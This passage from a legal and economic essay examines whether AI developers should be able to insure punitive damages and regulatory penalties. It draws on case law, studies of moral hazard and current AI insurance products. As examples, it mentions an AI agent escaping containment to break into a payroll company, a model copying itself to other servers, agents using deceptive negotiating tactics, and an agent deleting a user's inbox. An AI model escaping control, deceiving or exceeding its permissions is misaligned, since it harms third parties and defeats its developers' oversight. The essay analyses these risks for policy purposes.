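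The table applies Florida's rule in *Bould* to the escaped agent. It assumes that a jury adds $80m in punitive damages whenever the law allows, and that the developer has a $10m deductible and $100m of cover above it.

| Developer's own conduct | If its liability is direct | If the agent counts as an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Owes nothing | Owes $20m; developer pays $10m, insurer $10m |
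| Careless | Owes $20m; developer pays $10m, insurer $10m | Owes $100m; developer pays $10m, insurer $90m |
| Reckless | Owes $100m; developer pays $90m, insurer $10m | The same |

A reckless developer gets the same result either way, because the exception for employers doesn't cover an employer's own recklessness. A careless developer also pays $10m either way, at least until its premium rises. The choice mostly affects whether the insurer pays the payroll company another $80m.

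There are good arguments for treating the agent like an employee. Ayres and Balkin think a company should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with an AI program. Yet under direct liability, a careless developer that replaces a malicious tester with an equally destructive agent cuts what it owes from $100m to $20m. Ehrlich's worry about delegation also seems to apply, since a developer running thousands of agents can't watch each one closely. *Governing AI Agents* suggests that the case for applying agency law may grow stronger as the systems become more autonomous, although it also quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's view that agency law stops being useful at that point.

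But a court can punish an employee. In *Bould* the driver owed damages too, so an insurer's payment for the company still left the driver liable. If an insurer pays for an AI agent's conduct, nobody is left to punish. Employers also don't design their employees, whereas a developer trains the agent, sets its task and builds the environment meant to contain it. If the developer was only careless, an $80m punitive award would rest on an intention the court had merely presumed. Alderman's objection to punishing blameless employers is even stronger here.

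Direct liability therefore seems the better answer for now. That could change if courts could penalise agents themselves, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes. The agent would then be a wrongdoer separate from the company, which would make it much more like an employee.

If a developer is directly liable for what its AI agent does, the exception for vicarious liability does not apply to the agent's acts. In a state that allows cover only under that exception, the developer could not insure punitive damages for an escape, because it would owe them only if it had been reckless. Its lawyers would try to attribute the fault to a human employee. If an engineer had switched off the monitoring against instructions, the developer could argue that its liability was vicarious, and a court would have to decide how senior the people were who knew about it. This argument would rarely help with civil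 penalties under the frontier AI laws, because the duties to report incidents and follow a safety framework belong to the developer itself.

Developers may also find it harder over time to show that they were merely careless. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that releasing a powerful system into a high-risk setting without adequate safeguards may be reckless even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. In the paper's experiments, agents kept pursuing a goal after repeated failures, and negotiating agents adopted deceptive tactics to get better terms. These were small tests in controlled conditions, but each published result makes it harder for a developer to claim it didn't know of the risk. Avoiding tests so as not to find out may not help, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The paper is about criminal recklessness, but the test for punitive damages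 is similar. So an insurer might be free to pay for the industry's first escape but not for a later one, once the risk is well known. Since the attack on Hugging Face, few frontier developers could claim they had never heard of it.

A developer could lose more cover than it expects if the law presumes that its agent had intentions. If a court presumed that the agent meant to break into the payroll company and treated that intention as the developer's own, the standard exclusion for intended harm would remove cover for compensation as well. A small developer might then be unable to pay the payroll company. Ayres and Balkin's other proposal, holding the developer to a standard of reasonable care, avoids this because carelessness is insurable.

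Strict liability doesn't depend on fault, so there would be little reason to forbid insurance for it. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) discusses an AI system that leaves its parent company's control and sets up a business. A court could hold the company strictly liable even if it couldn't have foreseen or prevented this.

Cyber Daily's *Cyber insurers change policies to cover rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are considering whether a rogue agent matches their policies' description of a cyber criminal. If it doesn't, a company that a rogue agent attacks might not be able to claim on its own cyber policy.

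A compulsory share would make most of these distinctions less important. If insurers could pay any punitive damages but the developer had to bear a fifth, the reckless developer in the table would pay its $10m deductible and $16m of the award, a total of $26m instead of $90m under Florida's rule. The total would be the same whether or not the court compared the agent to an employee.

### When nobody decides who was at fault

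Rules based on fault work only if someone decides whose fault it was. The jury in *Bould* could have held the company liable for keeping a bad driver or simply for employing him, and the verdict did not specify which. The Florida judges ruled against the insurer, Hartford, because it could have asked for a more specific verdict and hadn't. In *Pan-Oceanic*, the Illinois court ruled against the policyholder, partly because the policyholder had not shown that its liability was vicarious. The same kind of unspecific verdict might therefore count against the insurer in Florida and the policyholder in Illinois.

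Pan-Oceanic's jury had also found against the company but not against its driver. The court relied on McQueen's allegation that the company itself had been reckless in sending out an unsafe load. A verdict over an escaped agent would often find the company liable but no employee, so a developer in Illinois would start at a disadvantage. It might also wait years to learn who must pay, since the appeals court did not decide this for Pan-Oceanic's punitive damages until April 2026, fourteen years after the crash.

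Settlements make these rules harder to apply, because the parties usually agree on a sum without agreeing on who did what. In the Res-Care case, the trial judge had to hold a separate trial to work out how much of the settlement was punitive. If the parties had labelled the money themselves, the label might have meant little, because the family would have received the same amount either way and the company would have wanted to call it all compensation so that its insurer had to pay. A victim's lawyers may also prefer to allege carelessness if that keeps the insurer's money available.

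Bott (2026), in *Insurers Say Prairie Farms' Policies Don't Cover $191M Verdict*, reports that two insurers are disputing in an Illinois federal court whether their policies cover a $191.5m punitive award. The award followed the death of a man who was transporting dry ice for a subsidiary of Prairie Farms, a dairy company.

With AI agents, the facts may be hard to establish. The actuary Li, in *The new liability surface of AI agents*, describes an agent called OpenClaw that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was hard to work out what the agent had done and why, because agents leave sparse records and don't behave the same way twice. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts that companies will blame the developer when an agent causes harm, and that developers will reply that the customer set it up wrongly. A rule that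 depends on whether someone was careless or reckless gives them something else to dispute.

A compulsory share reduces the amount in dispute. A court would still have to separate punishment from compensation in a settlement like Res-Care's, but if the company's share had been a fifth, the two sides would have been arguing over about $1m instead of the actual $5m. When a court or regulator imposes a civil penalty, this dispute doesn't arise, because the order states the amount.

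## Does insurance make companies less careful?

Making a company bear part of every penalty would also give it more reason to take care. How much more depends on the size of its share and on whether the insurer charges less to companies that take more care. Economists and lawyers have studied both points among drivers, petrol stations, doctors and company directors. Their work suggests that people take less care when an insurer pays and the premium stays the same, but that a premium based on risk can restore much of the lost care. There is very little evidence on insurance for penalties themselves.

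### When a safeguard pays for itself

In the opening example, a $20m safeguard cut the yearly chance of a $1bn penalty from 5% to 1%. A fully insured developer bought it with a risk-based premium but not with a flat one. Most real policies are somewhere between these extremes. A company that wants to keep its costs down will buy a safeguard if

Δp × F × [d + (1 − d)t] ≥ c

Here Δp is the fall in the yearly chance of a penalty, F is the size of the penalty and c is the yearly cost of the safeguard. The company bears a share d of the penalty and the insurer pays the rest. The term t is the share of the insurer's saving that reaches the company as a lower premium.

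Δp × F is the average yearly saving in penalties, which is 4% of $1bn, or $40m. The company gets a share d of this directly, because it pays less in penalties. The rest goes to the insurer, which passes a fraction t of it on to the company. The term in square brackets is the total share the company gets, which is 1 if it has no insurance.

Suppose the developer has full insurance (d = 0) and the insurer passes on a quarter of its saving (t = 0.25). The safeguard then saves the developer $10m a year, so the developer won't buy it for $20m. If the developer has to pay 40% of any penalty itself, the safeguard saves it $40m × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25), or $22m a year, so it buys the safeguard.

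| Share of the penalty the developer bears | Share of the insurer's saving that must reach the premium |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A tenth | 44% |
| A fifth | 38% |
| 40% | 17% |
| Half | None |

A company with poorly priced insurance may still buy some safeguards. The fully insured developer with t = 0.25 would buy any safeguard that cost up to $10m and achieved the same result. It would skip those costing between $10m and $40m, although each would save more than it cost. Insurance is therefore more likely to discourage an expensive precaution, such as delaying a release for months, than a cheap one, such as an extra test.

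The policy's limit also matters. If the developer has a $10m deductible and $100m of cover above it, it would have to pay $900m of a $1bn penalty itself. The safeguard would then save it at least $36m a year, so it would buy the safeguard whether or not the insurer lowers the premium. With this policy, insurance could change the decision only for penalties between $500m and $600m. Below $500m the safeguard isn't worth buying even without insurance, and above $600m the uninsured part of the penalty is enough to justify it. A small policy therefore does little to weaken a very large penalty, provided the developer can pay the rest.

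A ban on insuring penalties works much like requiring developers to bear a share of the loss, because a developer that causes an accident usually owes compensation too. Suppose the $1bn consists of a $400m penalty and $600m in compensation. If the developer can insure only the compensation, it bears 40% of the total. With t = 0.25, the safeguard then saves it $22m instead of $10m, which is enough to make the safeguard worth buying.

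The formula leaves out costs that no insurer covers, such as bad publicity, lost customers or an order to withdraw a model. These give even a fully insured company some reason to be careful. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a company would go bankrupt before paying. And it counts hiding incidents as a safeguard, along with preventing them, because both can reduce the chance of a penalty.

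### Drivers who had to buy insurance

It is hard to measure whether insurance makes people careless, because careless people may be the most eager to buy it. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) gives the example of banks in Kansas that joined a state deposit insurance scheme. These banks failed more often than others, but nobody could tell whether the insurance had made them reckless or whether reckless banks had been more likely to join.

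Laws that force people to buy insurance help with this problem. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied road deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when most states made car insurance compulsory. They estimated how deaths changed when these laws, rather than drivers' own choices, reduced the number of uninsured drivers, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year.

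Compulsory insurance cut the share of drivers without insurance, which averaged about 13%, by 2.4 percentage points. Each one-point drop in that share was associated with about 2% more road deaths. Cohen and Dehejia conclude that people drove less carefully once an insurer would pay for the harm they caused.

The estimate looks too large to take literally. If the 1% of drivers who became insured had previously caused 1% of deaths, they would have to cause three times as many once insured to raise the total by 2%. Uninsured drivers may be more dangerous than average, which would make the change less extreme but still dramatic.

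The 2% estimate also fits poorly with another of Cohen and Dehejia's results. If compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, and each point of reduction added 2% to deaths, the laws should have raised deaths by about 5%. When the researchers directly compared deaths with and without the laws, they found no clear effect. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured, now illegally, drove more carefully and offset the harm. But the same offset should have shrunk the 2% estimate. When they looked only at the four years around each law, the 2% effect was no longer statistically significant, though they had far fewer observations.

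Cohen and Dehejia also found that deaths rose by about 6% in states with "no-fault" laws, which limit the right of accident victims to sue the driver who hurt them. Earlier researchers had disagreed, with some finding more deaths, some no effect and one pair fewer. Cohen and Dehejia improved on that work by separating the effect of no-fault laws from that of compulsory insurance, which states often introduced together. This is indirect evidence about insurance, because no-fault laws reduce what a careless driver owes, while insurance pays it for them. It does suggest that the prospect of having to pay affects how people drive.

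*On the Road Again* uses data on American states from 1982 to 2006 and finds higher death rates in states that raised the minimum insurance drivers must buy. In the formula, a higher minimum reduces d, the share that a driver might have to pay. The result is an association, and states that raised their minimums may have changed in other ways too.

Even insured drivers have a strong reason to avoid crashes, because they might die. Executives who release an unsafe AI model usually face no such danger, so insurance might reduce their care more than it reduces a driver's.

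### Premiums that depend on the state of the tank

Yin and colleagues studied what happens when the premium depends on the precautions a customer takes. In the late 1980s new federal rules required the owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund that paid for the clean-up and for harm to neighbours. Owners typically paid about $100 a tank each year, however old or rusty it was. The Michigan and Illinois funds ran out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its own to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

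Private insurers charged much more for risky tanks. In 1997 one insurer quoted $825 a year for a new three-tank system with modern equipment and $3,800 for a bare steel system from 1975. Another refused to insure the old system. Insurers also raised premiums after a leak.

At these prices, some precautions saved owners more than they cost. Yin and colleagues estimate that replacing a station's three 25-year-old tanks a year early would cost the owner about $2,700, mainly in interest, and cut that year's premium by about $3,300 at one insurer's rates. An owner covered by a state fund would have had the same cost but no reduction in its fee.

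The researchers then compared the number of leaks before and after Michigan's switch.

| State | Insurance after 1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal standards for tanks were getting stricter and many stations were closing. But they fell by about 1.5 more per 100 sites in Michigan than in Illinois, which amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000 per leak, that saved roughly $400m.

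About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open, which got rid of more of their old tanks than stations in the other states did. The rest came from stations that closed. Stations closed at about the same rate in all three states, but the ones that closed in Michigan were leakier. An insurer that charges heavily for bad risks can thus reduce accidents by making the worst operators close as well as by making the others more careful.

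Only Michigan switched, so something else specific to that state could have contributed. Michigan also began with the most leaks and the oldest tanks, which gave it the most room to improve. But catching up wouldn't explain why it ended with fewer leaks than Illinois. Private policies also had deductibles of at least $5,000, so owners may have taken more care partly because they bore more of each loss. Nine other states later closed their funds, and Yin and colleagues hoped someone would repeat the study there.

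Owners might have hidden leaks to protect their premiums, which would make private insurance look better than it was. The researchers doubt this happened much, because owners faced a penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report a leak, and inspectors checked the ground for leaks when an owner removed a tank.

This comparison of two kinds of insurance is the strongest evidence that pricing matters. It supports the argument for risk-based premiums, but it can't show whether private insurance made tank owners more or less careful than they would have been with none. The insurance covered clean-up and compensation, not penalties. Insurers could also assess the risk easily, because a tank's age and material predict most of it. The comparison doesn't show whether they could assess an AI developer nearly as well.

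### How much of the risk reaches the premium

Medical malpractice insurance provides a rough figure for t. *How Do Insurers Price Medical Malpractice Insurance?* (Black, Traczynski and Udalova, 2022) uses national data from 1990 to 2017 to compare premiums with what insurers spent on claims and legal defence. When these costs changed by 10%, premiums changed by only about 4%, even with up to four years to adjust. Standard theory predicts a change close to 10%.

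If premiums are about equal to costs, this corresponds to t = 0.4. A fully insured developer would then save only $16m by buying the $20m safeguard, so it wouldn't buy it. If the developer had to bear a fifth of any penalty, it would save $20.8m, just enough to make the safeguard worth buying. But the 0.4 figure is for the malpractice market, where a change in costs may affect many doctors at once. A single doctor who becomes more careful might save more or less than that figure implies.

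Black and colleagues also found that premiums were about 50% higher relative to insurers' costs in states that capped malpractice damages. Insurers there seem to have kept part of what the caps saved them. An AI insurer might likewise keep part of the saving when a developer becomes safer, especially if the developer has few other insurers to choose from.

Directors' and officers' insurance is a closer comparison, because the customers are large companies. It pays when shareholders sue a company's managers, and nearly every American public company buys it. *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (Baker and Griffith, 2007) cites an estimate that about 96% of settlements in shareholder class actions fell within typical insurance limits. The company and its managers therefore bear little of the cost directly, so any incentive to be careful has to come mainly from the premium.

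Griffith and Baker, the law professor who had argued for allowing insurance for punitive damages, interviewed 41 people in this business between late 2004 and early 2006, including 21 underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price. The underwriters started with a formula based mainly on a company's market value, then adjusted the price after looking into how its managers behaved. One recalled asking a finance chief whether his company had ever polluted an aquifer. The finance chief replied that it was a small one, which the underwriter took as a sign of a bad customer. One interviewee thought underwriters' judgement could move a price up or down by 40%. At one insurer, a very poor score for the board added 10% to 20% to the price.

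These insurers did try to charge risky companies more, but Baker and Griffith later concluded, in a 2010 book based on more than 100 interviews, that this didn't change how companies behaved. According to the D&O Diary, a blog whose author they interviewed, two of their reasons were that insurance is a tiny part of a large company's costs and that the difference between what risky and safe companies pay is fairly small. Suppose a company would pay $2m a year with a good board, and its weak board adds 15%. Improving the board would save $300,000 a year, which few chief executives would notice.

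Insurers might still make companies more careful by supervising them, but Baker and Griffith report in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006) that directors' insurers did not monitor their customers during the policy or control the cost of defending claims. Baker and Griffith partly blame managers, who buy the cover to protect themselves and have little wish for an insurer to watch them. They conclude that the insurance makes shareholder lawsuits a weaker deterrent.

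Baker and Griffith acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is. They also didn't measure misconduct, so their conclusion about deterrence rests on what insurers failed to do. Underwriters may have been unusually strict at the time, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. One broker said the scrutiny was already fading. Another said that one insurer would offer a risky customer a good deal if the insurer hadn't met its sales target by the end of the month. In the formula, t would then depend on the time of month as well as on the company's conduct.

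In *Changing Guards*, Verstein (2022) explains the lack of supervision differently. An insurer can ignore even very bad management because it expects to recover its losses from the same company in later years. Verstein proposes requiring companies to change insurers regularly.

If an insurer recovers its losses by charging a company higher premiums later, the company still has some reason to take care. But the managers who took the risk may have left by then, and later shareholders may bear the cost. This could easily happen at an AI company, where a fault in a model might lead to a penalty years after the model's release. Forcing companies to change insurers would give each insurer more reason to check its customers, but might also make it harder to recover losses through later premiums.

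There are some signs that directors' insurers supervise more when they have more at stake. Miazad (2024) interviewed insurance experts and found that these insurers were beginning to monitor how companies manage climate risk, because that risk threatens the insurance industry's finances. A catastrophe caused by AI might also threaten the industry's finances, but a $1m fine for a late report would not.

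Baker and Griffith proposed making companies bear part of each settlement, as in the compulsory share for penalties. The D&O Diary's *New German Statutory D&O Insurance Requirements* (2009) describes a similar rule for individuals, a German law that makes directors of stock corporations bear at least 10% of a loss. A yearly cap limits what a director pays, but it can't be lower than one and a half times the director's fixed pay. Suppose a director earning a fixed €1m a year causes a €50m loss. A tenth would be €5m, but the cap could reduce this to €1.5m, or 3% of the loss. That is still painful for a person, but a cap for an AI company would have to be much higher to have the same effect.

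### Evidence on insuring penalties

Nearly all of this evidence concerns insurance for compensation, clean-up costs or legal settlements. A dollar of compensation costs a company as much as a dollar of fines, so a company that skips safeguards because its insurer pays victims would probably do the same if its insurer paid fines. The size of the effect could differ, though, because some penalties follow deliberate decisions, such as hiding a report, and money may influence those decisions more than it influences accidents. A penalty also often comes with a finding that the company broke the law, so it may damage the company's reputation more than a settlement does, and that damage remains when an insurer pays.

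Viscusi and Born (2005), in *Damages Caps, Insurability, and the Performance of Medical Malpractice Insurance*, come closest to studying a ban. They used American insurers' financial records from 1984 to 1991 to see how changes in state law affected malpractice insurance. Some states barred insurers from paying punitive damages. These bans affected the insurance market, but limits on damages for pain and other non-financial harm had a larger effect.

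Lower insurance payouts in states that ban cover for punitive damages don't show whether doctors became more careful. Suppose insurers in a state pay out $100m a year, including $5m in punitive damages. If the state bans such cover, the insurers will pay $95m even if every doctor behaves as before. To test for moral hazard, someone would have to compare patient injuries in states with and without a ban.

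American banking might provide a better test. Banks may not buy insurance that pays civil penalties imposed on their directors and officers. According to Bank Director's *Civil Money Penalties*, this rule dates from 1996, but insurers went on selling the cover for about 20 years, typically with limits of $100,000 a person and $1m in total. In 2013 the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, reminded banks of the prohibition in its *Advisory Statement on Director and Officer Liability Insurance Policies*, according to an alert on JD Supra. Examiners also began checking policies for the forbidden cover, Bank Director reported.

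A researcher could compare banks that lost the cover with banks that never had it. If insurance had made directors careless, the banks that lost it should have broken fewer rules afterwards, relative to the others. If they did, that would be useful evidence that insuring penalties makes directors less careful. If they did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because $100,000 may be too little to change a wealthy director's behaviour. The penalties also fall on individuals, whereas the AI laws mostly penalise companies.

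New Zealand's ban on insuring workplace safety fines looks worth studying, but no published research appears to compare accidents before and after it. The 2015 Act would be a poor starting date because an earlier law had already made such insurance unlawful and the Act changed other safety rules at the same time. Researchers could compare New Zealand with Australia, where businesses could still insure these fines in 2016, but they would have to allow for differences in industries, enforcement and fines.

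France's insurance supervisor announced in 2025 that insurers may not pay administrative fines. Researchers could compare French companies before and after the announcement with companies in countries such as the Netherlands, where the law is uncertain. The effect may be weak because French courts have yet to confirm the supervisor's view, and some French insurers may already have been refusing to pay fines.

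### What a direct test would need

Researchers would first need to know who has insurance. Policies are usually confidential, and Baker and Griffith found no public data on the prices and limits of directors' cover. They proposed that the US securities regulator should make listed companies disclose theirs. Under a similar rule for AI developers, researchers could learn which companies have cover for penalties, how much of each penalty they would bear, and whether their premiums fall when they add safeguards. The change in premiums would be a direct measure of t.

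Researchers would also need to count accidents or broken rules rather than fines, because the number of fines depends partly on how hard regulators look. Yin and colleagues could count leaks because inspectors can test the soil under a petrol station. No equivalent test exists for an AI agent that escaped and came back without anyone outside the company noticing.

It would take a very long time to learn how insurance affects carefulness by studying only frontier developers. Suppose five have full insurance and a 5% chance of a penalty each year, while another five have no insurance and a 1% chance. After five years, there would be a 28% chance that none of the insured companies had been penalised, and a 22% chance that at least one of the uninsured companies had. Five years of penalty data could therefore suggest that insurance made companies safer, even though in this example it makes them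 five times as likely to be penalised each year.

Smaller and more frequent failures would be more informative. The yearly independent audits that Illinois's bill would require could show whether a developer ran the tests it promised and fixed the faults it found. Incident reports would help less, because an insured developer has less to fear from a penalty and may therefore report more incidents. It would then look more careless than an uninsured developer that did not report its own.

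## Can insurers make AI developers safer?

Michigan's petrol stations leaked less after private insurers began charging more for old tanks, but the insurers of company directors hardly supervised their customers. Supporters of insurable AI penalties often assume that AI insurers will behave like the tank insurers. So far, insurers sell so little cover for AI penalties that they gain almost nothing by supervising developers, and the cover is too small to make a large developer careless.

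### Insurers as private regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made a well-known case for insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). Their main comparison is with regulators and courts (quoted in Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). An insurer has to estimate how much harm an activity causes and decide which safety measures are worth having, as a regulator does. It also has to check claims and work out who caused the harm, as a court does. An insurer that does this badly loses its own money, so it has a reason to improve.

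An insurer can price risk, leave part of each loss with the customer, and refuse to cover anyone who lacks a particular safeguard. Insurers have sometimes changed a whole industry. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments still adopt the safety codes it drafts, according to CSIS. Car insurers paid for the research institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. Trout points out that a few large insurers can agree to share the cost of such research far more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers can.

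Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, disagreed in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). According to Trout, critics have found that some insurers did little about moral hazard, failed to cooperate with one another, or charged too little in order to win customers. Some encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Competition probably explains part of this. An insurer that requires an expensive safeguard may lose the customer to one that doesn't, and its rivals also benefit from any safety research it pays for.

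Both sides accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm. They disagree about how often, and Trout tries to work out when.

### Trout's case for a compulsory scheme

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up selling AI insurance. AIUC did not fund the article but has an interest in its conclusion, because a law requiring AI developers to buy insurance would create customers for specialist insurers. Trout and AIUC's co-founders, Dattani and Kvist, argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers could reward careful AI companies as fire insurers once rewarded safer buildings.

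The framework starts with how careful companies would be without insurance. If they would already take the right amount of care, insurance could only make things worse, because insurers would have nothing to correct and the moral hazard would remain. Insurance can reduce harm only if something else is already making companies careless, and if the insurer's efforts outweigh the extra carelessness its cover causes. According to Trout, companies may be careless because they have too little money to pay for the harm they do, expect a government bailout, are racing their competitors, or have overconfident managers.

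Trout then distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers can stop buying an unsafe product, which already gives a company some reason to protect them, but outsiders don't have this option. Insurers therefore have the most room to help with rare accidents that do more than $100m of damage to outsiders. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

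Frontier developers have several of these problems. They are racing for market share, and they may spend too little on safety research because rivals can use the results. They also share a reputation, so one company's disaster could damage all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged the nuclear industry.

Trout proposes that legislators require a few major developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes, ideally from a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Developers could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the risk would stay within the developer's own group. Trout doesn't expect such a mutual to appear without a law, and prefers this scheme to a broader one that would let developers buy shallow cover for everyday risks.

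If five developers form a mutual insurer and split every loss equally, one that causes a $1bn loss pays $200m and its four rivals pay the other $800m. The rivals have a strong reason to insist on safeguards, and they know better than an ordinary insurer what to look for. But sharing losses also weakens each developer's own reason to be careful, so the scheme reduces harm only if the developers can monitor each other. They may not want to open their systems to competitors, and a competitor might demand extra tests to delay a rival's release.

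With only one insurer, AI developers can't leave for a laxer one. They also can't switch if the insurer keeps the savings from their extra care, as malpractice insurers seem to have done in states that capped damages. That is a good reason to prefer a mutual insurer, which would return any surplus to its members.

Trout's framework supports compulsory insurance for compensation much more than it supports insurance for penalties. It concerns accidents, whereas hiding an incident from the state is deliberate. A legislature could adopt the scheme and still ban cover for penalties. In the earlier example, the $1bn loss consisted of $600m in compensation and a $400m penalty. An insurer that owed the $600m would already have a strong reason to inspect the developer, and the developer would still have to pay the $400m itself. Insuring the penalty too would give the insurer somewhat more reason to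 inspect, but would remove the developer's remaining share of the loss.

### What cyber insurance failed to do

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, think the history of cyber insurance is a warning. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) begins with California's SB 53. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made companies liable for harm caused by their AI systems, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 does not focus on liability and caps its penalties at $1m.

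The low cap matters because insurers supervise customers to avoid paying claims, and an insurer that expects to pay only small claims has little reason to learn how a developer tests its models. The Institute for Law & AI's comments (2025) on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* also say that insurance could encourage companies to measure risks and adopt safeguards, but probably wouldn't work without liability.

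Cyber insurers had claims to worry about, but they learned to price the risk and not to control it. CSIS estimates that their market took about 20 years to mature, and finds that it never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security.

Insurers may also have helped hide useful information. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods examined this in an earlier article, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Privilege keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential. If lawyers direct the investigation after a hack, the company has a better chance of keeping the findings out of court, but its insurer and other companies may never learn what went wrong. Trout cites the article as evidence that insurers have occasionally helped customers use lawyers to avoid liability.

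An AI insurer could be tempted in the same way. Suppose an agent escapes during a test and the developer faces a possible $100m penalty. Hiring lawyers who charge $2m and cut the chance of the penalty from 60% to 30% would save the insurer an expected $28m. A thorough written account of the escape might prevent the next one at a different company, but the insurer may never benefit from that. Laws that require developers to report incidents limit this tactic, but the reports may contain much less than a full investigation would uncover.

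There is also evidence that insurers can improve security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, so that a thief needs more than a stolen password to log in. CSIS itself claims that underwriters' requirements determined companies' cybersecurity practices, which is hard to reconcile with its complaint about verification. Perhaps insurers can spread a safeguard that is easy to name and check even if they don't know whether the rest of a company's security is any good. An outsider can check whether a company requires a second login step much more easily than whether a developer would notice an agent deceiving its monitors.

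Trout's scheme addresses one of these failures, because a single insurer has no rivals to undercut it. The insurer would still need another way to find out which safeguards work.

### Insurers are excluding AI

Most business policies predate generative AI and don't mention it, so insurers have been covering AI losses they never priced. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and compares it with the hacking losses insurers found themselves covering 20 years ago.

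In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three forms. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third removes cover for injury and damage from the part of a policy that covers finished products. The exclusions define generative AI broadly enough to include systems that write code, so they probably apply to most AI agents.

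American insurers usually need a state regulator's approval before they can use new wording. According to CSIS, The Information reported in April that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed such requests in 2026. One of them, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could then lose its cover because a lawsuit alleged the use of AI, even if nobody had used any. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

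These exclusions matter more for punitive damages than for fines, which general liability policies seldom cover anyway. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to hurt himself, and a jury awards $2m in compensation and $5m in punitive damages. Under the broadest ISO form, the insurer pays neither, even in a state that allows insurance for both. The developer bears its own punishment, as supporters of a ban want, but the user can't collect compensation from the insurer either.

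Some insurers sell AI cover separately. Munich Re has evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance, and Beazley's underwriters ask customers about their AI governance before agreeing to cover them. CSIS puts the highest limits for specialist products at $25m to $50m per customer.

In September, Beazley added two kinds of AI cover to its cyber policies, one for regulatory penalties and one for income a company loses by voluntarily shutting down an AI system (Recamara, 2026, *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*). The shutdown cover could make companies more careful. A business that loses $500,000 a day by switching off a faulty system has a strong reason to leave it running while engineers look for the fault, and insurance for the lost income weakens that reason. According to Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026),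 the penalty cover applies to unintentional breaches and is meant for companies that use AI in their business.

### Cover for the largest developers

OpenAI had obtained up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to Financial Times reporting that CSIS cites. Anthropic agreed to pay a copyright settlement of $1.5bn, at least five times the amount of OpenAI's cover, out of its own funds.

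Insurers worry more about many claims at once than about one big claim. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* quotes Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover. Kalinich thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m from one company's misfiring agent, but not a fault in a widely used model that caused a thousand losses at once. Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes any event that could cause widespread ones. That exclusion leaves out much of the catastrophic risk that Trout most wants insurers to supervise.

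OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their risks. A captive can give a company tax advantages and a disciplined way to save for losses. Like other forms of self-insurance, it creates little moral hazard. But it doesn't add independent scrutiny unless it passes some of the risk to outside reinsurers, which insure other insurers and might ask their own questions.

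### QBE's cover for AI Act fines

QBE sells the clearest example of insurance for AI penalties. In July 2025 it advertised "coverage for fines, penalties and defense costs for evolving regulations". QBE's *Insuring the Emerging AI Regulatory Landscape* describes the same cover as paying these costs "for AI violations". Neither description says that policyholders must comply with the EU's AI Act.

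*The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that QBE requires policyholders to demonstrate compliance with the Act's "governance framework" as a condition of cover. QBE has not confirmed this. If the condition exists, its value depends on what policyholders have to show, because a regulator can fine a company under the Act only for violating it.

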